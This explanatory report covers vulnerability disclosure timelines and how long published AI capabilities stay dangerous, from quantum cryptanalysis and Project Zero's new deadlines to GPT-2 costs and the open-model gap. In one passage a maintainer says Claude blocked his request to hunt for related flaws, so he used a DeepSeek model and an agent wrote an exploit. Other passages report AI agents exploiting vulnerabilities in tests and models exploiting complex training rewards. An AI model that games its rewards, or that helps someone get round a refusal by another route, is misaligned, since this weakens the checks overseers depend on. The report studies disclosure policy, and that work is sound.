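Google did have people to warn. According to Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google had engaged with the US government. A researcher from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the second-largest cryptocurrency, was also one of the paper's authors. The estimate was probably the most useful part of the warning, because everyone could use it to judge how urgently to prepare. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, praised the proof as a reasonable approach to a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

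Google's circuits stayed secret for about two months. Before they were reproduced, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described bugs in Google's checking program that let the security company forge a proof of a better circuit it didn't have. These were ordinary software flaws that Google, as the vendor, could fix. It did, and its scientific claims survived. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published his own circuits. According to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), they matched Google's and needed about 10% fewer of the most demanding operations, but slightly more qubits.

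Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement for Google, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that an earlier Google paper on another subject already contained the key idea, and the team knew anyone could make the connection. He thought announcing a secret improvement had also drawn attention to the problem and assured people that a solution existed, and he concluded, "We should just publish openly."

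His conclusion seems right for this case. Google aimed to move to new cryptography by 2029, and two months of secrecy are of little use to people who need about three years. But the secrecy didn't harm defenders much either, since they had the estimate. The case would have been a more serious test if someone had already built the computer. Only a handful of organisations are likely to be able to build one at first, but defenders couldn't rely on that to prevent attacks, since a hostile government that had one would be very unlikely to agree to switch it off.

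### A theorem with nothing to patch

The fast algorithm for 3-SAT, from October 2026, is even less like a software flaw. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways, can all be met at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the hardest cases take time that grows exponentially with their size. OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI on 26 October, and Anthropic posted another. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers had simpler proofs within days.

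Researchers will have to recheck the many theorems that assumed the hypothesis, but they didn't need a head start over criminals to do so. An algorithm can be faster in theory for very large problems and still be useless for breaking into anything. Publishing at once was therefore the sensible choice, and it let others simplify the result.

It is less clear what the companies should have done with an algorithm that was fast in practice. Engineers express many kinds of problems as 3-SAT, from checking chip designs to searching for some kinds of encryption key. A developer with a fast method could warn banks, browser makers and governments, but no vendor could fix the problem for all of them. Each of the thousands of potential defenders would have different things to replace, and chip designers would want the method as soon as possible.

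### Chokepoints, whatever the finding is called

These cases suggest that telling somebody first works well when a small group controls a step that attackers must get through, and that it matters little whether the finding is a bug, a broken algorithm or a new capability. HAWK's designers and the DNA suppliers were such groups. The chemists in 2022 and the owners of dormant bitcoins had no such group.

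The rule also explains why some findings go badly even when there is a vendor. Master-keyed locks had manufacturers, but someone still had to visit each building to fix them. The same flaw can also be fixable by a vendor in one system and not in another. Browser makers and the operators of large websites can move much of the internet's traffic to new cryptography without asking each user, and Babbush and colleagues note that some of this traffic already uses it. Bitcoin depends on the same kind of mathematics as the old cryptography, but no one can make the change for its users.

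Somebody who discovers a dangerous capability therefore has to look beyond the people who built the model for someone who can act on the warning. The clearinghouse in Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities could help by identifying which company or agency controls the relevant step, but it couldn't help much if no such step existed.

The DNA case is the best example of the rule, but it also contradicts part of it. The suppliers controlled the chokepoint, heard the warning early and acted on it. In software, the finder could then have published everything, but the researchers still kept the most sensitive material behind an application process because the patch had not removed the danger.

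Screening reaches only some suppliers of synthetic DNA. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* credits it with making dangerous sequences harder to obtain from "participating commercial providers". Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, and this should close some of the gaps. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* proposes free, automatic screening that would work on these machines too.

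The other reason is harder to fix with legislation. Screening tools mostly look for resemblance to known dangers, and better design tools can produce proteins that do the same job with less and less resemblance. According to the proposal for free screening, this will gradually make screening less effective, though screening may still keep the worst agents out of most people's reach for many years. In July 2026, most of the people behind the original patches published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which examined how far such screening can go in an age of AI-assisted design.

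A correct patch for the X-ray program will keep working against the damaged image file, but the DNA suppliers' patch works only until somebody designs a protein it doesn't recognise. So the rule is reliable for deciding whom to tell, but much less reliable for deciding when it is safe to publish the rest. When a small group controls a chokepoint, it can be worth keeping a secret for a while. How long depends on whether the group's repair lasts and how soon someone else finds the same thing.

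## How long a disclosed software flaw stays dangerous

A published software flaw normally becomes less dangerous with time, because each patched computer is one fewer for attackers to break into. The danger may rise at first, especially if someone releases a working exploit before the patch is ready, because attackers read advisories too. How fast it then falls depends on several groups, including vendors and customers. In 2001 Culp mostly blamed customers for the delay, while Schneier blamed vendors.

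### Whose delay it is

| Step | Who can speed it up | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the report | The vendor's security staff | Reproducing the problem, and sorting serious reports from trivial ones |
| Writing the patch | The vendor's developers | Looking for related mistakes, and making sure the patch breaks nothing else |
| Shipping the patch | The vendor, and companies that build its code into their own products | Release schedules, and adapting the patch to older versions |
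| Installing the patch | Whoever runs the program | Testing, inconvenience, or not knowing that the patch exists |

Months can pass between writing a patch and shipping it. In February 2026, OpenAI found and fixed a flaw in Brotli, a Google library that compresses web pages. But nobody marked it as a security problem, so no patch shipped until October, according to *Brotli's "harmless" bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The flaw also affected Python, curl and other programs that use Brotli. During those eight months, anyone who read the corrected code closely could presumably have found the flaw in the old version.

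The "patch gap" is the time between a patch's release and its installation. Much of it is due to users who put off updates, but vendors can shorten it too. Madhavapeddy (2026) points out in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that Google has built small, frequent updates into its Chrome browser so that fixes reach users directly. Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, can't do the same because he doesn't control the computers that run OCaml programs.

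Some flaws stay dangerous indefinitely. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, call a flaw "immortal" if the vendor no longer maintains the product and so will never repair it. Other flaws disappear from the latest version when programmers rewrite the code, sometimes without anyone noticing the security problem. Attackers can still use these flaws against people who run an older version.

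### How long flaws stayed secret before AI

An embargo makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw while the vendor is working on it. In 2017, two research groups tried to measure how often someone else finds the same flaw, and they got very different answers.

Ablon and Bogart, researchers at the RAND Corporation in the United States, studied data from a private group, code-named BUSBY, that looked for software flaws and built exploits for them. They used the group as a stand-in for a government with a secret stockpile of exploits. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. These targeted products from 64 vendors, most often Microsoft products and the Linux operating system. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown when the data ended in March 2016.

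Nobody knows when those surviving flaws will become public, but leaving them out would make the average life too short. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For the 127 exploits with good enough dates, they estimated that a flaw stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found it. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

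They also wrote that any given exploit was likely to last between 5.39 and 8.84 years. This can't be right, since half of the exploits lasted less than 1.5 years or more than 9.5 years. The range from 5.39 to 8.84 years probably describes the uncertainty in the average.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* measures rediscovery using a hypothetical owner who checks a stockpile of flaws once a year. At each check, according to Ablon's slides for the paper, the owner counts and discards the flaws that other people have found and published. In the median year, this removed about 5.7% of the stockpile. With a check every 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and with a single check after 14 years it was 40%. The yearly results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, which is larger than the median itself.

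These numbers seemed to support governments keeping flaws secret. In *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, Clary (2017) suggested that American intelligence agencies "may be stockpiling just enough". But BUSBY's flaws counted as rediscovered only if they became public, so the data missed any that a rival government found and kept secret. Clary thought this might matter less than it seems, because rival agencies may be looking for flaws in different places. The figures also leave out theft, and outsiders had recently obtained CIA and NSA hacking tools. Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws.

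In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied 2,679 records of flaws reported to vendors. The records came from Chrome, Android, the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Almost all the flaws were of high or critical severity. The researchers counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it.

Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that figure is based on 57 flaws and unreliable records. For example, two teams independently found OpenSSL's most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

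These are the corrected figures. In the first version of the paper, Herr and colleagues relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicates, but some of those duplicates came from Google's testing software reporting the same bug twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

The corrected figures are probably still too low. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out, so the count mostly stops there, and criminals who find a flaw don't report it. Other errors raise the figures. Some people submit the same bug under several names to collect more than one reward, and researchers who follow each other's work aren't completely independent.

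The difference from RAND's result is still large. After three months, other people had rediscovered less than 1% of BUSBY's flaws, but 9.5% of those in Chrome and 20.2% of those in Android. This is most likely because the two studies measured different kinds of flaws. BUSBY chose flaws that were useful for secret operations, and its researchers may have found them by methods that public bug hunters rarely use. Many people search the code of Chrome and Android with similar tools, often for a reward.

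The results from Herr and colleagues are more relevant to someone deciding how long to keep a reported flaw secret. They suggest that a 90-day embargo is a reasonable risk, since even in Android, about four out of five flaws went three months without a second report.

The 2017 figures also gave little reason to shorten the disclosure deadline. More than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, when few vendors could have finished a patch. In Chrome, the share of flaws rediscovered rose only from 6.9% after one month to 9.5% after three, so publishing on day 30 instead of day 90 would have avoided less than three percentage points of rediscovery. In Android, it would have avoided about six. The argument for a shorter deadline therefore depends on conditions having changed since 2017.

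### Finding a flaw from a hint

Madhavapeddy gives a first-hand account of what has changed. In August 2026 he released a fix for a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The flaw let visitors request files outside the folder the server was meant to share. Someone had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable model and reported it privately about a week earlier.

Before studying the repair in detail, he asked Claude to look for similar problems. Claude's safeguards blocked the request, so he used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found several related flaws. His agent then wrote a working exploit in under a minute.

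BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into an exploit. This comparison exaggerates the change, because about half of the flaws they exploited involved corrupting a computer's memory, which is usually much harder than asking a server for the wrong file. But the difference would still be very large after a big adjustment for this.

Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed repair publicly so that other programmers could review it. Review normally takes a few days, and a release within a week or two would be reasonable. But about ten minutes after he posted the repair, his own website was receiving requests that tried to exploit the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code for repairs like his.

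He may well be right, but the timing doesn't prove it, because the trick is old and automated scanners constantly try it on web servers. His own experiment also began with more than a vague rumour, since he knew which library to search and roughly what kind of mistake to look for. But a public fix gives an attacker at least that much information, and usually more.

He also cites an earlier experiment by Fang and colleagues, who gave a GPT-4 agent descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) with the descriptions and one (7%) without. GPT-4 is now very old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do alone, but it suggests how much a short description can help.

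The broader statistics are harder to interpret. According to Madhavapeddy, Google's M-Trends report for 2026 found that the first attack now comes an average of seven days before the patch. In 2018 and 2019 it came about 63 days after. But the average gap had already reached zero in 2024, when AI models were much weaker, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The average also covers only flaws that attackers exploited.

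Individual cases are better evidence of how quickly attackers act. In 2026 attackers tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, nine hours after its advisory appeared, although nobody had published an exploit. Attempts to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, began 20 hours after its advisory. A clinic that used either tool and installed updates once a month would almost certainly not have fixed the flaw before the attempts began.

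By September, Schneier (2026) had repeated Madhavapeddy's account in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, with a comment from the programmer Simon Willison that such speed seemed incompatible with the way open-source projects use embargoes. Two months later, two prominent finders of software flaws changed their rules.

### Google and Anthropic shorten their deadlines

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It announced its new policy on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 16 November.

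| Policy | From report to publication | Extra time after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days before full technical details |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others | 30 days before full technical details |

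*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains why Project Zero changed its disclosure policy. AI models help attackers find flaws sooner and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. They also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch, so quickly that Project Zero now treats the time between patch and exploit as zero, an assumption it calls reasonable but imperfect. The old policy's extra 30 days were meant to let users install the patch before the details came out. Project Zero thinks this delay now mainly gives people a false sense of secrecy.

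The third reason is the number of reports. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old rules, its staff often needed several messages to agree with a vendor on whether a flaw was fixed. Now they publish on the scheduled day whether or not it is fixed, so software can handle most of the process.

In the examples in Project Zero's standing policy, the details of a flaw come out on day 90 whether the vendor ships a patch on day 47, on day 90, or not at all. A vendor that works quickly therefore leaves its customers time to install the patch before publication, 43 days in the first example. That time protects customers less than it used to if attackers can study the patch, but some attackers may not bother until they see the details.

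Project Zero shortens its deadline to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. It may also publish earlier if someone else has made the details public, and will do so if the vendor asks.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) similarly argues that the old deadlines assumed repairs at human speed and little chance of rediscovery, and that neither assumption still holds. When a maintainer doesn't answer, the company now aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

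Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, while Anthropic gives vendors less time for more serious ones. Silvanovich defends the uniform deadline by arguing that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. It seems right to consider both, though the difference between the policies may not matter much in practice because Project Zero reports only fairly serious flaws.

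Both teams are well placed to notice rediscovery, since they report many flaws and learn when someone else found one first. But neither announcement gives a rediscovery rate to compare with the figures from 2017. In one case, the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find one of two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. This fits the two teams' explanation, although Heartbleed also had two finders, long before AI could do this work.

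Anthropic also admitted that it had missed its existing 90-day deadline for some high- and critical-severity flaws, which were still not public. It gave their maintainers another 30 days before it would publish. It didn't say how many flaws there were or why it had let the deadlines pass. Since vendors respond only to a credible threat of publication, a 30-day limit that regularly slips could achieve less than a 90-day limit that is enforced. Project Zero has been stricter, making five exceptions in 12 years.

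### Who will write all the patches?

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They objected mainly that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. Project Zero accepted this, so its policy shortens the deadline in stages.

Vendors also worried that their developers would repair Project Zero's flaws first because those had the strictest deadline, even when other people had reported worse ones. They thought some vendors might also stop trying if they saw that they couldn't meet the deadline. The gradual schedule helps with the second problem but does little about the first. If a company can repair ten flaws a month and receives thirty reports, a shorter deadline for five of them mostly changes which flaws it repairs first.

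This problem is more severe for volunteers who maintain open-source software. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl, a program that moves data across the internet, joined a free Anthropic service that scans code for flaws. On 5 November, the maintainers received a single email disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs.

The maintainers spent several days assessing the 45 reported vulnerabilities. They confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described.

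Stenberg still considered the reports good in one sense, since 41 of them identified a real problem. But he thought the scanner labeled far too many things as vulnerabilities and the reports were too long. Some came with a patch that was almost right, but more often a maintainer had to read the whole report and write the fix. Nearly two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

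Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as these reports. Curl had also asked for the scan, though Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider if the findings stayed this trivial. For flaws that do have a deadline, Anthropic promises to send a patch or mitigation where possible and to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending it many reports. This should help, but a maintainer still has to check that the suggested patch works and doesn't break anything.

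Curl's maintainers have responded partly by discussing minor flaws in public from the start instead of keeping them secret, so that outsiders can help judge the reports and write the fixes. Stenberg assumed that if Anthropic hadn't found these flaws, somebody else with a good model would have. When many people can find a trivial flaw, keeping it secret makes work for the maintainers and protects almost nobody.

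Madhavapeddy reports an unsustainable surge of work since Claude Fable came out. He cites a May 2026 paper arguing that the limiting factor is now how quickly defenders can repair flaws. Models can produce exploits very fast, but writing a patch that doesn't break something else is harder, and many small projects have no access to the strongest models. If that's right, a shorter deadline will speed up repairs mainly at companies that can afford more developers or better tools. Elsewhere, it may just let attackers learn about unfixed flaws sooner.

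Red Hat's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that the speed of AI can't override the need for a process that depends on people and trust. Red Hat sells and supports a version of Linux. Companies like it often have to adapt somebody else's patch for older versions that their customers still use, so they need to hear about a flaw before the public does.

In October, OpenAI proposed a process, described by Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, that would give some companies a head start before a patch is public. First the maintainers would confirm the flaw and test a patch, partly by having strong AI models look for ways around it. Distributors, website hosts and security companies would then get early notice so they could adapt the patch or block attacks. Governments would join next, followed by more of the organisations that run the software.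 After the patch was public, everyone involved would keep helping the remaining users install it.

The proposal came out of the work on the PHP flaws, which took two months, twice as long as Anthropic will soon allow for a serious flaw. OpenAI did not set a length for the embargo and asked maintainers and other experts for advice.

Early notice also makes a leak more likely, and leaks are now more dangerous because Madhavapeddy's agent needed little more than a hint. OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". Under its plan, the maintainers decide who hears first, based on how much an organisation can do to protect others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. For PHP, a few large hosting companies could protect many websites, so telling them early was probably worth the risk. Telling hundreds of small ones would be harder to justify.

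### When a patch can't be hurried

Both policies allow for flaws that nobody can repair in a month. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero will continue to make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let programs read data they shouldn't have access to. A vendor can't replace a processor with a software update. Even so, Project Zero wants hardware makers to plan for sudden disclosure, since an attacker might find the next such flaw first. Vendors can sometimes reduce the danger without a patch, for example by temporarily switching off the affected part of a program.

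Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the vendor if a flaw is in critical infrastructure or requires a change to a technical specification. A power station operator may have to wait months to shut down a machine and update it. After a specification is corrected, everyone who uses it still has to change their own products, as with MD5.

Some AI researchers take their disclosure deadlines from software security. Researchers gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing their attack on ChatGPT's training data, which was sensible at the time. But anyone who now calls 90 days the security norm is citing a rule that Project Zero and Anthropic are abandoning. The rule was never universal either, since CERT/CC's deadline is 45 days.

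Shortening the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 wouldn't make the analogy much better. Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening the secrecy period because vendors can write and ship patches sooner if they have to, and both make exceptions when vendors can't. If a dangerous AI capability has no patch, a shorter deadline can't speed up a repair, though other people may still discover the capability soon.

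## How long a published AI capability stays dangerous

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A software flaw, by contrast, usually becomes less dangerous as customers install the patch.

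People who call a capability permanent may mean that nobody can recall it, that no fix makes it less useful to attackers, or that later work builds on it and makes it more dangerous.

Nobody can take back a published AI capability or a published software exploit, but this permanence matters only if the knowledge keeps working. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. By November 2026 physicists could learn the method from an introductory text, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The damaged image file that attacks the dental clinics' X-ray program might also stay online for decades, but it would be harmless once every clinic had the patch.

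The lack of a fix is a bigger difference. Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from outside AI. Better drones have let people disrupt airports and attack oil facilities, and in 2020 defenders had no cheap and effective defense, because a drone can approach many parts of a site by many routes. The drone has no faulty part that its maker could repair.

Later work could make a published AI method even more dangerous. Other researchers can make it cheaper, apply it to more models or combine it with other methods, whereas a flaw in one program mostly stays as it is until someone patches it.

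### How much time publication gives attackers

A simple mathematical model can illustrate, but not establish, how much the lack of a fix matters. Some of its numbers come from software, not AI.

Publishing a software flaw helps attackers only until the flaw is fixed or until they would have learned of it from an independent discovery, whichever comes first.

Suppose 1 in every 100 unprotected computers gets a fix each day. A computer then waits 100 days for its fix on average, which is 1 divided by the daily rate. Suppose also that attackers would have had a 1-in-100 chance each day of discovering the flaw independently. Publication stops giving them extra time when either event happens. The chance of that is about 2 in 100 each day, so the extra time averages about 50 days. In general, if fixes arrive at rate *f* and independent discovery at rate *d*, the average extra time is 1/(*f* + *d*).

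If customers fix half of the installations in 97 days at a constant rate, *f* is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by 97, or about 0.71% of the remaining installations a day. The average wait is 140 days, longer than 97 because a few customers take a very long time. Ablon and Bogart found a rate of independent discovery of 5.7% a year in their median year, which is about 0.016% a day. Adding the two rates gives 0.73% a day, which lowers the average wait to about 137 days.

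A capability with no fix has an *f* of zero, so only independent discovery can end the extra time.

| Illustration | Fixes | Independent discovery | Extra time for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, rarely rediscovered | Half in 97 days | 5.7% a year | About 137 days |
| Software flaw, often rediscovered | Half in 97 days | After 18 months on average | About 111 days |
| Capability, rarely rediscovered | None | 5.7% a year | About 17 years |
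| Capability, often rediscovered | None | After 18 months on average | 18 months |

Much faster rediscovery shortens the extra time the software flaw stays dangerous by only 26 days, because the patch usually comes first. It cuts the capability's extra time from 17 years to 18 months. How long a published capability does additional harm therefore depends on how soon somebody else would have found it.

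The model leaves out a major benefit of publishing a software flaw. A patch also takes the flaw away from attackers who already had it. At Ablon and Bogart's rate, an attacker with a secret flaw would keep it for about 17 years before somebody else published it and customers started installing a patch. Publishing it today would prevent those 17 years of use. If every day of use did the same harm, taking the flaw from one such attacker would make up for giving it to about 45 others for 137 days each.

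Publishing a capability that has no fix doesn't bring this benefit. If one gang has privately invented a way to clone voices, publishing the method gives it to other gangs without taking it away from the first. The model therefore overstates the harm of software disclosure, but no similar benefit offsets the 18 months or 17 years that a capability stays dangerous.

Real rates aren't constant. Many customers install a patch in the first few weeks, and some never do. AI discoveries may come in clusters, when faster chips or a new technique puts an idea within many people's reach. The figures are useful for comparing cases but not for forecasting.

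### GPT-2 for $48

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is a good test of what happens to a capability over several years. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has repeatedly retrained comparable models, estimates that training it originally cost about $43,000. That paid for 32 of Google's AI chips for a week.

| Date | Equipment and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
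| 2019 | 32 Google TPU chips, 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips, 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 chips, 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100 chips, 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100 chips, 2 hours | $48 |

The 2024 figure is for the full-size GPT-2. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) reports that Karpathy reproduced it with improved hardware, software and data. The later figures are for newer designs that do at least as well. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes the October version as slightly better than GPT-2, and the 2026 versions had to beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. By January 2026 the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

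Much of this comes from other people's published work. Karpathy credits many of the improvements to a public project that trains small models as fast as possible. Switching to a dataset from Nvidia cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to the project page for *nanochat*, Karpathy's training program. A training run can cost as little as $15 on rented spare computing capacity.

Later work built on the capability, and many more people could afford it. Hugo Vergnes, working in his evenings, trained a model that scored 0.384 on the same tests, compared with GPT-2's 0.257. The training run cost $998 (Vergnes, 2026, *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*). By contrast, the number of computers vulnerable to a patched software flaw normally shrinks over the same period.

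But GPT-2 doesn't necessarily become more dangerous as it gets cheaper. Karpathy compares chatting with his cheap model to talking to a kindergartener. A spammer can now download a far better model for free, so GPT-2's capability, though still available, adds almost nothing to the harm anyone could do.

The falling cost of training also limits what OpenAI could have achieved by keeping GPT-2's weights private permanently. For a while, secrecy would have stopped people who couldn't spend $43,000. By 2026 it would have given the public almost no protection, since anyone with $48 and some technical skill could train an equivalent model. When a method is public and computing keeps getting cheaper, withholding the weights only delays access, whether or not the developer intends it to be temporary.

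### How quickly others reproduced R1

The method behind R1 spread much faster. To train an early version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a base model questions with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics problems, and the model wrote several answers to each. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the settings for one smaller version, which used 32 questions per training step and 16 answers per question.

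DeepSeek didn't need people to write examples of good reasoning to train R1-Zero. It used simple rules to reward answers that were correct and in the required format, and training made such answers more likely. As training continued, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to stop and reconsider its approach. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so for R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples, a reward for sticking to one language, and a further round of training on human preferences.

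DeepSeek published the weights and an outline of the method but not the training data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reported that it also left out many of the training settings. Other researchers quickly filled in the gaps. By March 2025, two months after R1 came out, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) had reported success with an even simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. More complicated rewards turned out to be unnecessary, and the model could exploit them.

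The same month, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tried the R1-Zero method on ten base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They suspected that earlier reproductions had made the method look easier than it was, because most had used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which could already follow instructions and reflect on their answers before training. They got the method to work on models from other families too, but those models behaved differently during training, and the team had to watch each one carefully.

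Other groups had R1 write out its reasoning on many problems and trained smaller models to imitate that reasoning. DeepSeek had done this itself with 800,000 examples, which it didn't release. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues list two outside projects whose models of the same size scored 72.7% and 73.0%, the second with fewer than 80,000 examples. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published solutions by R1 to 220,000 mathematics problems so that anyone could do the same.

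These projects matched DeepSeek's smaller models, not the full R1. They also relied on reasoning that R1 had generated, so the paper alone wouldn't have been enough. A developer that wants to slow imitators would have to consider who can collect its model's outputs as well as who can read the method.

Later researchers extended the method beyond questions with checkable answers. For open-ended tasks, *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) used a second model to score each answer from −5 to 5. The R1 method cannot be recalled, and it has also proved permanent in that others build on it.

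R1 was partly a rediscovery. OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it was trained, and Zhang and colleagues describe R1's performance as comparable to o1's. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1's weights became public 130 days after a closed model first reached the same score.

If 130 days were the average time to rediscovery, publication would give attackers 130 extra days, slightly less than for the patched software flaw. One case can't establish an average, and DeepSeek had a large hint because o1's release showed that such a model was possible. Still, Shevlane and Dafoe expected software flaws to be easier to rediscover than scientific results, but here a competitor matched the result within months, while most of the flaws Ablon and Bogart studied stayed secret for more than a year.

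### The gap between open and closed models

Raschka's method gives a rough idea of how long capabilities stay out of reach of people who want to run a model without the developer's supervision. It counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

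Dborin predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that open models would catch up with closed ones by that date. They didn't, but the gap is far smaller than it was in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research company, scored Meta's open Llama 2 at 39.9 on a combined scale, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's open V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

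Estimates of how far open models currently lag depend on the tests used. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones. AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks specifically at hacking.

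| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
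| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The wider gap on private tests may mean that some developers train their models to do well on the public ones. If so, the shorter estimates make open models look closer than they are.

AISI's tests come closest to measuring a danger directly. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, at about $46 per run compared with $85 for the closed model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was an easier target than a well-protected company.

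Through most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. It warned that the narrower gap since then might not last, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

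A four-month lag doesn't mean every secret method gets out in four months. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap may be longer. Competitors also learn from closed models and published papers, and might take longer to catch up if the leaders shared less. But a government could secretly match a closed model without appearing in these comparisons.

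The largest open models are expensive to run, but that barrier is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year.

### Delaying publication or withholding it

Some people reply that a delay achieves little because other developers will soon find any important AI capability. We can use the model to compare a six-month delay with permanent withholding for a capability that has no fix. A delay stops helping once somebody else publishes the capability, so a delay of length *t* keeps it from attackers for an average of (1 − e^(−*dt*))/*d*, where *d* is the rate at which others would publish it.

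| Average time until someone else publishes | Time gained by a six-month delay | Time gained by permanent withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.1 months | 4 months |
| 18 months | 5.1 months | 18 months |
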